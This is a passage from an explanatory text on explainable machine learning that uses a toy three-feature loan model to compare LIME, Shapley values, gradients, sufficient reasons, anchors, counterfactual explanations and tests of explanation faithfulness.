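|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all eight types count equally) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
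| 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Close to 0 (only the nearest neighbours matter) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Income ranks first with a factor of 1/2 and last with a factor of 1/3, and it's hard to think of a reason to prefer either factor. Gosiewska and Biecek make a similar complaint about tabular data in general, where people can define similarity in many ways and must also choose a distribution for drawing the altered cases.

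Checking how well the surrogate fits doesn't settle which neighbourhood to use, because the surrogate makes errors with either weighting. With equal weights, it returns 0.5 for the rejected applicant, halfway between rejection and approval, so it fails on the case it should explain. The narrowest fit is exactly right about the applicant and her three neighbours, but it returns 2 for someone with all three advantages, where approval is 1, and it wrongly approves people with low debt who lack steady income. It is reliable only for what would happen if the applicant changed one thing. For her purposes it's probably the better of the two, as long as someone tells her how small the neighbourhood was.

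LIME's coefficients measure relative importance and needn't add up to the difference from a baseline. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of fit gives exact Shapley values under certain conditions. Each altered version must treat some features as known and the rest as unknown, the surrogate must match v exactly when all or none of the features are known, and the other versions must be given particular weights. Those weights are largest for sets with very few or nearly all of the features known, so a version that has almost nothing in common with the applicant can count as much as one that is almost identical to her. Shapley values are local in that they explain one output, but they depend on the model's behaviour far from that case.

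### Gradients

For a model whose output changes smoothly, such as most neural networks, software can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. This takes much less computation than testing sets of features, because one backward pass through a network gives the gradient for every pixel of an image.

To try this on the loan model, we need a smooth version of its rule. The formula income × (debt + history − debt × history) matches the rule for all eight types, with the same 0s and 1s as before. For the rejected applicant, the gradient is 0 for income, 1 for debt and 1 for history, like LIME's narrowest fit. For an approved applicant with all three advantages, it is 1, 0, 0. Debt and history get zero because she would keep her loan if only one of them got worse. She would lose it if both did, but the gradient doesn't show this because it measures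 the effect of changing one feature at a time.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, follows a straight line from a baseline to the case. Each feature's share is its total change along the line multiplied by the output's average gradient with respect to that feature. With the applicant who has all three advantages as the baseline, the rejected applicant's shares are 0, −1/2 and −1/2. These equal the Shapley values for the same baseline, although the two methods can differ for other models. Integrated gradients still requires choosing a baseline, and most points along the line are unrealistic, such as an applicant whose debt is 40% of the way from low to high.

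### Can an irrelevant feature get the largest share?

Steady income got +5/24 against the whole population, although it made no difference to the rejection. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) regard results like this as a fundamental flaw in using Shapley values for explanation. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. The only such set for the rejected applicant is high debt and short history, so her steady income is irrelevant.

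In the loan model, the irrelevant feature at least gets the smallest share, but this isn't true of every model. *Explainability is Not a Game*, the later version of their article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a hypothetical college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honors student. For other students, it predicts 7 if they study arts and come from an urban household, 4 if they study arts and come from a non-urban household, and 0 if they study anything else. The example concerns an honors student from an urban household who studies science. Her honors status alone guarantees the prediction of 1.

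In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) calculate her Shapley values against the whole population step by step. The values are 0 for honors status, +0.083 for the urban household and −0.5 for science. Honors status is the only relevant feature, but its value is 0 because its effects cancel out exactly over all the orders in which we could learn the features. The average prediction over all students is 17/12, and learning first that she is an honors student lowers it to 1. If we already know that she studies science, the average is 1/2, and learning of her honors status raises it to 1.

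The ranking also depends on the model's predictions for students very unlike her. If the model predicted 3 and 2 activities instead of 7 and 4 for the arts students without honors, and its predictions for all honors students stayed the same, her shares would be about +0.28, +0.03 and −0.22, and honors status would rank first.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked how common such cases are in every yes/no model with four yes/no features, except the two that always return the same answer. In 61.7% of the models, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This overstates how often a person would meet the problem, because a model counts even if the problem occurs for only one of its 16 possible inputs. Their figures imply that the problem affected about 10% of model-input pairs. An irrelevant feature ranked above all the others in fewer than 0.2% of pairs. *A Refutation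 of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones in larger yes/no models.

The problem also occurs in models that weren't designed to produce it. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) tested two decision trees from other people's publications. In a medical tree that uses signs such as neck stiffness and vomiting, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases, or 19.7%. In a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe, it happened in 82 of 486 cases, or 16.8%. These percentages give every combination of feature values equal weight, so the rate among real patients could be higher or lower.

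A better reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate several meanings of "this feature doesn't matter". A model's output might not depend on the feature anywhere, or just not near one case. The feature might also be statistically unrelated to the outcome, or useless for prediction. They argue that these meanings answer different scientific questions, and that people should compare methods only when they address the same question. The student's household doesn't matter for honors students but does matter to the model as a whole, so giving it a non-zero share isn't a mathematical error when the baseline is the whole population.

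Huang and Marques-Silva already knew of this reply and were not persuaded. They quote a 2010 paper by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who recommended Shapley values partly because a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets zero. Huang and Marques-Silva take "influence" in its ordinary sense and conclude that their examples disprove the claim. But the dummy axiom guarantees zero only for features that never change v, so their examples refute a common interpretation of Shapley's theorem, not the theorem itself. The axiom also doesn't imply that a feature with a value of zero had no effect on v. Someone who saw "honors status: 0" in an explanation would almost certainly conclude, wrongly, that honors status had no effect.

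Choosing a different baseline can work for the loan applicant, but it isn't a general solution. Comparing the honors student with a humanities student without honors from a non-urban household gives honors status +1 and the other features 0, as the critics want. But comparing her with an arts student without honors from a non-urban household gives −1.5 for honors status, +1 for the urban household and −2.5 for science, so an irrelevant feature, science, again ranks first. Huang and Marques-Silva report that single baselines did even worse than population averages in their early experiments.

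Practical experience can't settle this either. The newsletter post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends imperfect methods in general because several of them, including SHAP, usually gave its author a fairly coherent picture of a model, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. Methods that agree about a model's general behaviour could still all give a feature a misleading share in one person's case.

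### Changing the value function

The critics have since narrowed their complaint. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problems to SHAP's value function, v, and keep Shapley's formula. Several repairs therefore replace only v.

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) designed VARSHAP to stop distant cases from affecting the shares. They cite a proof that two models can behave identically around a case and still get arbitrarily different attributions from SHAP or integrated gradients, because the models differ elsewhere. VARSHAP draws the unknown features from a bell curve centred on the case, so it tests only nearby values. It also defines v as the variance of the output instead of its average, so a feature gets a large share if fixing its value removes much of the variation in the output. They report that VARSHAP outperformed LIME and KernelSHAP on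 both artificial and real data.

The user still has to set the width of the bell curve, which brings back LIME's problem of choosing a neighbourhood. The shares also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, which a loan applicant would want to know. In a weighted sum, a feature with weight *w* gets a share of −*w*² times the variance of its perturbed values, so the sign of *w* is lost. The perturbed values must also average out to the case's own value, which works for income in dollars but not for a yes/no feature. If "high debt" sometimes changes to "low debt" and never to anything higher, the average falls below "high".

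Létoffé and colleagues build relevance into the value function. Their v(S) is 1 if the known feature values guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. The honors student's shares become 1 for honors status and 0 for the rest. The loan applicant's shares become 0 for steady income and 1/2 each for high debt and short history. Under this definition, a feature's share is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

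They compared nuSHAP, a tool that approximates these shares, with SHAP on 11 datasets, scoring from 0 to 1 how far the two tools' rankings agree about the top few features. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. The tools often pick out different features, but this counts against SHAP only if one already accepts relevance as the standard.

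The new shares also leave out information that some people would want, such as the fact that the applicant's steady income worked in her favour. They are less useful for scores than for yes/no decisions. If each of 291 features shifts a risk estimate slightly, only the complete set of values guarantees that exact estimate, so every feature gets a share of 1/291. Létoffé and colleagues handle numerical outputs by letting the user decide how large a change counts as a difference.

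## Influence as what was enough and what would have changed the output

The rejected applicant may want to know whether her high debt and short history were enough by themselves for a rejection, and what would have got her the loan. Shares don't answer either question. Answering them doesn't require a baseline, because both answers depend only on what the model returns for particular combinations of feature values.

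### Sufficient reasons

A set of feature values is enough for an output if the model returns that output whatever values the other features take. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, proposed explaining an output with a smallest such set, and Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, named it a sufficient reason. "Smallest" means that the set would no longer be enough if any value were removed, though another sufficient reason for the same output may contain fewer values.

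The only sufficient reason for the applicant's output is high debt together with a short history, since neither is enough alone. Marques-Silva and Huang's test of relevance, which her steady income failed, is also based on sufficient reasons.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) describes a simple way to find a sufficient reason. The method starts with all of the case's feature values and tries dropping each one in turn. Each time, it uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, to check whether any setting of the dropped features would change the output. If one would, the method restores the value it just dropped. For the applicant, it drops income but keeps debt and history. Because the solver rules out every exception, the remaining values are guaranteed to produce the same output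 from the model.

The solver also rules out exceptions that could never occur. In a population where high debt always comes with a short history, "high debt" alone would guarantee rejection for every real applicant, but the solver would still include both conditions in the reason. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) shows that accounting for such links between features can make reasons less redundant, though it can make them harder to compute.

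Many outputs have more than one sufficient reason. If an applicant has steady income, low debt and a long history, steady income with low debt is enough for approval, and so is steady income with a long history. Darwiche and Hirth call a feature value necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, as steady income does here, and they prove that changing one necessary value always changes the output. They reserve the word "because" for outputs with a single sufficient reason. By their rule, a lender can tell our applicant that it rejected her because of her high debt and short history, but it can't present either of the two reasons for the approval as *the* reason.

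A single output can have many sufficient reasons. Shih and colleagues studied a model that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes. Its classification of one Republican had 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. When Ignatiev and colleagues trained four small neural networks on the same voting records, they found reasons of only three to five votes for the same man. These results don't conflict because each reason describes a different model. But someone still has to choose which of the 30 reasons to show, even though all are equally sufficient.

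### Anchors

A single rare exception stops a set of feature values from being a sufficient reason. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) allows some exceptions. An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies, and almost all cases that satisfy it get the same output. Its precision is the proportion of cases satisfying the rule that get that output, and its coverage is the proportion of all cases that satisfy the rule. The method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that are precise enough.

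These are the figures for some rules that are true of the rejected applicant:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 5/8 | 1 |
| Short history | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Steady income and short history | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| High debt and short history | 1 | 1/4 |
| Steady income, high debt and short history | 1 | 1/8 |

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of 95%. Only the last two rules reach it, and "high debt and short history" is chosen because it covers twice as many people as the other. If the lender accepted 70%, "short history" alone would qualify and cover even more people, and the applicant might never learn that her debt had counted against her.

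Precision also depends on who applies. Suppose that only 4% of people with a short history had both steady income and low debt. The model and her sufficient reason would stay the same, but "short history" would now have a precision of 96% and qualify as an anchor, even though the model would still approve that 4%.

Anchors work on models of almost any kind. The software starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step, it estimates the precision of the candidate rules by running the model on sampled cases, then keeps the ten best. On data from the lending website Lending Club, a credit score of 649 or below was enough to anchor the prediction "bad loan". Another anchor revealed a defect in a system that answers questions about photographs. For one picture of a dog, the word "What" was enough for the answer "dog", and the system gave the same answer to "What toenail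 is paired in this flowchart?"

Anchors are less helpful for a case close to the model's threshold, where almost any change alters the output. The anchor for one such case, a prediction that a man earned over $50,000, had to include nine of his 12 feature values, so it would apply to hardly anyone else.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict what models would do in new cases, or to answer "I don't know". On income data, students who had seen one anchor made a prediction in only 43% of cases, but were right every time they did. Students who had seen one LIME explanation made a prediction in 89% of cases and were right 68% of the time. The LIME group therefore predicted more cases correctly overall, about 61%, but made a wrong prediction in another 28%.

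### What would have got her the loan

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggested directly answering the rejected applicant's other question, what would have changed the output. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the case for which the output would have been different, ideally with as little changed as possible. Their example is a person who earns £30,000 and would have got a loan with an income of £45,000. The rejected applicant has two counterfactual explanations, because either low debt or a long history alone would have changed the output. According to Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, such explanations have since become the standard approach to helping people understand and respond to automated decisions.

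"As little as possible" requires a way to compare changes in different features. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature typically varies in the data and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here x is the original case, x′ is the changed one, and MADₖ is the median distance of feature *k*'s values from their median. Minimizing a sum of absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

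The choice of distance strongly affects which changes the search finds. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction, they searched for the smallest change that would have made the prediction average. With a plain squared distance, the search lowered his grade average to −1.6, which is impossible. With the formula above, it left his grade average unchanged and lowered his exam score to 32.4. For two Black students with below-average predictions, the closest change included changing their race to white, which showed that the network was using race.

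The formula doesn't help our applicant much, since her two counterfactuals each change one yes/no feature. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals in such cases. Huang and Grote suggest letting people try a limited number of their own changes, mainly to help them contest decisions. The limit matters to a lender that wants to keep its model secret, because eight queries would reveal the whole loan model.

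### Assumptions behind the advice

A counterfactual explanation is true of the model if the changed case gets the other output, but it can still be bad advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that people can change features only through actions, and one action often changes several features. Someone who needs a higher income may find a better-paid job, but this resets their length of employment, and a model that uses both features may reject them again. Waiting for a raise increases both income and length of employment, so a smaller raise than the explanation suggests might be enough.

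Scaling by the data doesn't measure how hard a change is for a person either. Suppose a borrower could qualify with $7,000 more income or one more year in his job. If one lender's data equates a year of employment with $5,000 of income, the extra year is the smaller change. If another's equates it with $10,000, the extra income is the smaller change. The two lenders would give him different advice even if their models were identical, and neither would know which change was easier for him. They could ask about his health, family and plans, but as Barocas and colleagues note, he would then be giving up privacy to get better advice.

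Leaving out features that a person can't change seems sensible for advice, but it would have hidden the role of race in the law school example.

Our applicant could also make a mistake because the explanation leaves something out. Suppose the lender tells her that low debt would have got her the loan. She leaves her steady job for better-paid freelance work, pays off her debt and applies again. The model rejects her because she no longer has a steady income. Her counterfactual and her sufficient reason were both correct, but neither mentioned income. The lender could have prevented this by adding the sufficient reason for the approval it described, which is steady income with low debt.

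The model may also change before she reapplies, since lenders retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues have argued that a lender should then treat the explanation as a promise. Even if the model stays the same, a change in the right direction may not help her. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. Darwiche and Hirth give an example in which changing either of two features reverses the output, but changing both restores it. If a lender's model worked this way, an applicant could be refused again because she made both changes, when either one alone would have been enough.

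Finally, lenders can approve loans at different interest rates. An explanation of how to get a loan at a high rate may not help someone who would accept only a low one.

### When no single change would help

If a man has none of the three advantages, his lack of steady income is enough for rejection, and so is his high debt together with his short history. A test that changes one feature at a time wrongly indicates that none of the three influenced the rejection. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, and philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

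Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, deal with such cases by allowing an effect to depend on its cause under a contingency, meaning a supposition about other facts. If the man's debt had been low, a steady income would have got him the loan, so his lack of a steady income is a cause of the rejection. If his income had been steady, either low debt or a long history would have been enough, so his high debt and short history are causes too. The definition allows only suppositions under which the original outcome still occurs as long as the suspected cause stays in place.

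This doesn't make everything a cause. The first applicant's steady income did not cause her rejection, because losing it would not get her the loan, no matter what else we suppose.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later replaced these suppositions with a stricter rule. A set of feature values is an actual cause of an output if it meets three conditions:

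1. The case has those feature values, and the model gave that output.
2. Changing them would change the output, possibly while some other variables are frozen at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

No single feature value now counts as a cause for the man, but two pairs do: no steady income with high debt, and no steady income with a short history. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this definition, and in that sense all three feature values still count. He also says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one. For a loan applicant, the pairs are probably more useful than three separate causes, because each pair also shows what he would have to change.

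Causes can also come in degrees. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses a measure from Halpern's work that divides 1 by the total number of feature values in the cause and frozen variables. If lightning and an arsonist would each have started a forest fire alone, both get 1/2. The man's three feature values also get 1/2 each. The first applicant's high debt and short history get 1 each, because changing either one would have changed the output. These numbers are therefore not shares of a fixed total.

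The order in which software checks the features can also affect which feature counts as the cause. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, yet people call her throw, not Billy's, the cause. Halpern includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle and holds it at "no", as actually happened. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

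Suppose the lender's software checks debt and history first and stops if both are bad, so it never reaches the man's income. If we hold "failed the income check" fixed at "no", low debt alone would have got him the loan. His high debt and short history each become a cause on their own, and his lack of steady income is no longer one. Software that checked income first would approve the same people, but his lack of steady income would be a cause and his debt and history would not.

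Halpern and Pearl accept that what counts as a cause depends on which variables are in the causal model. For advice, it is safer to include only the features and the output. If the lender told the man only about the check he failed, he might pay off his debt and then fail the next check.

### Two descriptions of the same condition

Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals are answers to different questions, but either can be worked out from the other. To reverse an output, a change must make at least one condition false in every sufficient reason for it. The man's sufficient reasons are "no steady income" and "high debt and short history", so there are exactly two smallest changes: his income and his debt, or his income and his history.

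Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, derive both from one formula, the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". For the man it can be written in two ways:

- No steady income, or both high debt and a short history.
- No steady income or high debt, and also no steady income or a short history.

The first line lists what was enough for the denial. Making either half of the second line false would get him the loan, so each half lists what he would have to change together. Darwiche and Ji call these halves necessary reasons and show that they correspond to contrastive explanations, which answer "why this output rather than another?"

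The table compares these answers with Shapley values measured against the whole population, in the order income, debt, history.

| Applicant | Sufficient reasons | Smallest changes that reverse the output | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, high debt, short history (rejected) | High debt and short history | Low debt; or long history | +5/24, −7/24, −7/24 |
| None of the advantages (rejected) | No steady income; or high debt and short history | Steady income and low debt; or steady income and long history | −5/24, −2/24, −2/24 |
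| All three advantages (approved) | Steady income and low debt; or steady income and long history | No steady income; or high debt and short history | +11/24, +2/24, +2/24 |

The man's lack of steady income gets the largest share of his rejection, which is reasonable because it was enough by itself to get him rejected. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that fixing it would help, but fixing it alone wouldn't change the decision. For the first applicant, the shares for debt and history don't show that fixing either one would be enough to get her approved. Only the Shapley values show that her steady income worked in her favour.

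Other attributions do worse on the man's case. The gradient is zero for all three features, and so are the coefficients of LIME's narrowest fit. Both methods measure the effect of one change at a time, so they fail in the same way as the but-for test.

Necessity and sufficiency can also be measured by degree. Precision already measures sufficiency this way. Among all applicants, "no steady income" has a precision of 1 and "high debt" has 3/4. For necessity, Halpern and Pearl mention a measure studied by Jin Tian and Pearl, the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Of the four rejected types without steady income, three would have got the loan with it, which gives 3/4. Of the three rejected types with high debt, only one would have got the loan with low debt, which gives 1/3. Lack of steady income therefore ranks higher on both measures. These figures describe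 rejected applicants in general, but neither change would have got the man himself the loan.

### The cost of exact reasons

One run of the model can confirm that a counterfactual works. Confirming a sufficient reason means ruling out every exception, and each extra yes/no feature doubles the number of combinations to check. A solver can avoid listing them by analyzing the model's equations, but this becomes slow as models grow. Proving that a counterfactual is the smallest change that works requires a similar search.

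In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues searched for sets of feature values that were enough to determine a neural network's output. For networks with up to 20 hidden neurons and tables of 9 to 32 features, this usually took less than a second per case. On a dataset of Australian credit applications with 14 features, one feature value was enough for some outputs, while others needed all 14, and the average was about nine. For images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, the search took about 53 seconds per image on networks of similar size, and the average set contained 64% of the pixels, or about 500. The researchers could not find a set with the fewest possible pixels for any image within an hour.

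The order in which the software tries to drop features affects the result. When it started from the top left corner of an image, its reasons were concentrated at the bottom. With the man's rejection, if it tries to drop his income first, it returns "high debt and short history"; if it starts with debt, it returns "no steady income". Both are correct, but he would learn about only one of his two obstacles.

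The exact computation is much easier for some kinds of model. Darwiche and Ji derived formulas that efficiently give the complete reason for decision trees, including trees with numerical features and more than two possible outputs. Their algorithm can use such formulas to list all the shortest necessary reasons in time that grows manageably with the length of the list, but finding even one shortest *sufficient* reason remains hard.

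For large networks, researchers can settle for a weaker guarantee. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) do this for ResNet50, an image network with about 25 million parameters. They rank an image's pixels with an attribution method such as SHAP, keep those above a cutoff and replace the rest with a fixed baseline. They choose the cutoff on a separate set of images so that the remaining pixels preserve the prediction at a rate the user selects, such as 90% of images. Of the five attribution methods they tried, a fast approximation of SHAP was best at both preserving predictions and keeping the selected regions small.

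This takes far less computation than ruling out every exception, but it tests only one replacement for the missing pixels. In the loan model, if the baseline were the applicant with no advantages, "high debt" alone would count as enough for the first applicant's rejection. So would an empty list, because the model rejects the baseline too. If the baseline were the applicant with all three advantages, a list would have to include both "high debt" and "short history" to count as enough, and adding the first applicant's steady income would make no difference.

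## Tests of whether an explanation is true of the model

The Dutch insurer Achmea trained a model to flag possible fraud in sick-leave insurance. The model combined 100 random forests of 500 decision trees each and returned one score for each policy. In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) explained individual scores with three techniques, which identified different features as important. Five fraud experts and several data science teams at the company still trusted the explanations, even when the researchers tried to provoke doubt.

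The explanations were clearly persuasive, but that is no evidence that they were faithful, meaning true of the model. Some explanations are easy to check. We can confirm that high debt and a short history were enough for rejection by running the loan model twice, once with steady income and once without. A share of −7/24 is harder to check because it depends on the baseline and on how features are removed, and software usually has to estimate it when there are many features. Researchers therefore often rely on indirect tests.

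### Deleting the features that an explanation names

In a deletion test, the tester removes the feature that the explanation ranks highest and runs the model, then removes the second as well and runs it again, and so on down the ranking. If the ranking is right, the first few removals should change the output a lot.

Suppose we remove a feature of the rejected applicant by averaging the model's output over both of that feature's values. If we remove features in the order debt, history, income, the average rises from 0 to 1/2 after one removal and 3/4 after two. If the order is income, debt, history, the average is still 0 after one removal and 1/4 after two. The first ranking raises the average faster, so it correctly scores better on the test.

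But the result depends on what replaces the removed values. If the replacements come from an applicant with none of the three advantages, our applicant stays rejected whatever we remove, so every ranking gets the same score. The test also unfairly favors methods that replace features in the same way it does. Baer, Zhang and colleagues note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) that scores can also vary with the predicted class, and that different versions of the test can disagree.

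Removing features can also create impossible cases, like the 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the output may then change even if the removed feature didn't matter. One way to avoid this is to delete the top features from the whole dataset, train a new model and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. However, Krishna, Han and colleagues point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that people often have to explain models they have no access to, which rules out retraining.

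Retraining also changes the model under test. Suppose high debt always comes with a short credit history. A model trained without the debt column can use credit history instead and lose no accuracy. Debt would then look unimportant, even if the original model had relied on it and ignored credit history.

### Randomizing the model's weights

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that doesn't require knowing the right explanation. It has four steps:

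1. Explain one output of a trained neural network.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards.
3. Explain the network's output for the same input again.
4. Compare the two explanations.

Replacing a network's trained weights with random ones destroys what it learned, so a faithful explanation should change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test on methods meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to the network's output. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant, produced almost the same picture after randomization. It was largely tracing the edges of objects in the photograph, which probably made its pictures look convincing.

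We can do something similar to the loan model by replacing its rule with one that approves or rejects each of the eight types of applicant by coin toss. High debt and a short history guarantee rejection under only a quarter of such rules, so a method that gave this explanation whatever the rule was would usually be wrong.

The test can expose a method that ignores the model, but passing it proves very little. A program that used the weights to generate a random ranking of the features would also pass, because new weights would give a new ranking.

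### Planting the right answer

Researchers can also build a task in which they know which features matter, then compare explanations with that ground truth. The simplest approach is to generate data in which chosen features determine the correct label. But Baer and colleagues warn that a model can be accurate on such data without relying on the intended features, in which case a faithful explanation would score badly.

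Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this by taking the ground truth from the model's own behaviour. They build on FunnyBirds, an earlier collection of artificial bird pictures assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. To measure how much the wings mattered, they remove the wings from the picture and see how far the model's output falls:

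gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

In FunnyBirds, the training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is within the range of pictures the model was trained on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to bird silhouettes and to time series, which they made by following each silhouette's outline and recording the outline's distance from the centre. They also made a table with three numerical features, each divided into 100 steps. In this table, a feature's true importance is how much the output falls when the feature's value drops by one step.

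They tested nine explanation methods. The scores below measure how much each explanation's distribution of importance overlaps with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. Of the methods not yet described, DeepLIFT compares a network's internal signals with those for a baseline, LORE fits local decision rules, RISE hides random parts of the input, and T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series.

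| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP, two versions | – | 0.39 and 0.42 | – |

No method did well everywhere, and the ranking depended on the measure. On silhouettes, LIME came last by overlap but first, with 0.93, by how well it separated important from unimportant pixels. It groups pixels into patches that follow the bird's outline, so it easily gives the background no importance, but it still distributes importance wrongly among the bird's parts. KernelSHAP's score of 0.01 may also be due to the set-up, which treated each of up to 1,251 points in a series as a separate feature.

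The gradient scores almost perfectly in the table because the test measures the fall in output after one small step, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. If we apply the same definition of "true" importance to the loan model, the approved applicant with all three advantages gets importances of 1, 0 and 0 for income, debt and history, the same as her gradient. Her Shapley values, +11/24, +2/24 and +2/24, overlap with these by only 0.73 once we scale them to add up to 1. Yet it isn't a mistake for SHAP to give debt and history some importance, since she would lose the loan if both got worse. A low score on such a test shows that a method doesn't measure the quantity the testers chose, but the method may have been meant to measure a different one.

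### Different methods, same model

Practitioners often run several methods on the same output. Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always did so, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a method report that a bankruptcy contributed to a loan denial while another reported that it counted against denial. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' complaints into six measures:

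| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The fraction of the top *k* features that two explanations share |
| Rank agreement | The fraction they share and put in the same position |
| Sign agreement | The fraction they share and give the same direction |
| Signed rank agreement | The fraction they share with the same position and direction |
| Rank correlation | How similarly they order a chosen set of features, from −1 to 1 |
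| Pairwise rank agreement | The fraction of pairs of features that they put in the same order |

One study applied six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, to models for four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs ranked fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used patches of pixels. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

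Since the model and the case were the same, these differences must come from the methods. Some arise because the methods measure different quantities. On the reoffending data, SmoothGrad agreed closely with plain gradients, and integrated gradients agreed closely with gradient times input, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. The first two methods measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature, while the other two measure how much the feature's actual value contributed. If the model is a weighted sum, debt can have a large gradient for a borrower with no debt, yet contribute nothing to the output. Both numbers are correct, but a person who sees two bar charts labelled "importance" can't tell that they show different quantities.

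In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. This might spare people some confusion, but methods can agree and still be misleading. For example, the gradient and LIME's narrowest fit both give zero to every feature of the man with none of the three advantages.

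### Different models, same prediction

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used the same explanation method, SHAP, on different models. For each of 24 datasets, the study trained four models built from decision trees and one logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. It then selected the test cases that all five models labelled the same way and compared the SHAP feature rankings of every pair of models, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

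The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of them. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. Among 200 people whose income two of the models classified the same way, the top three features differed for 99.5%. The tree model consistently relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor checking for sex discrimination might therefore investigate one model and pass the other.

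Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the class of model. In a tree, the effect of one feature can depend on another, as with debt and history in the loan model. A weighted sum can't represent that dependence.

The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the gap. In one control experiment, explanations of XGBoost models (tree models) trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, against 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost makes no random choices by default, so the study may have compared each model with itself. Neural networks, which start from random weights, averaged only 0.552 with each other, not much more than the 0.509 they averaged with other classes of model. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, which can remove features differently. With LIME, on five of the datasets, the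 gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement was 0.078, compared with 0.261 in the main study.

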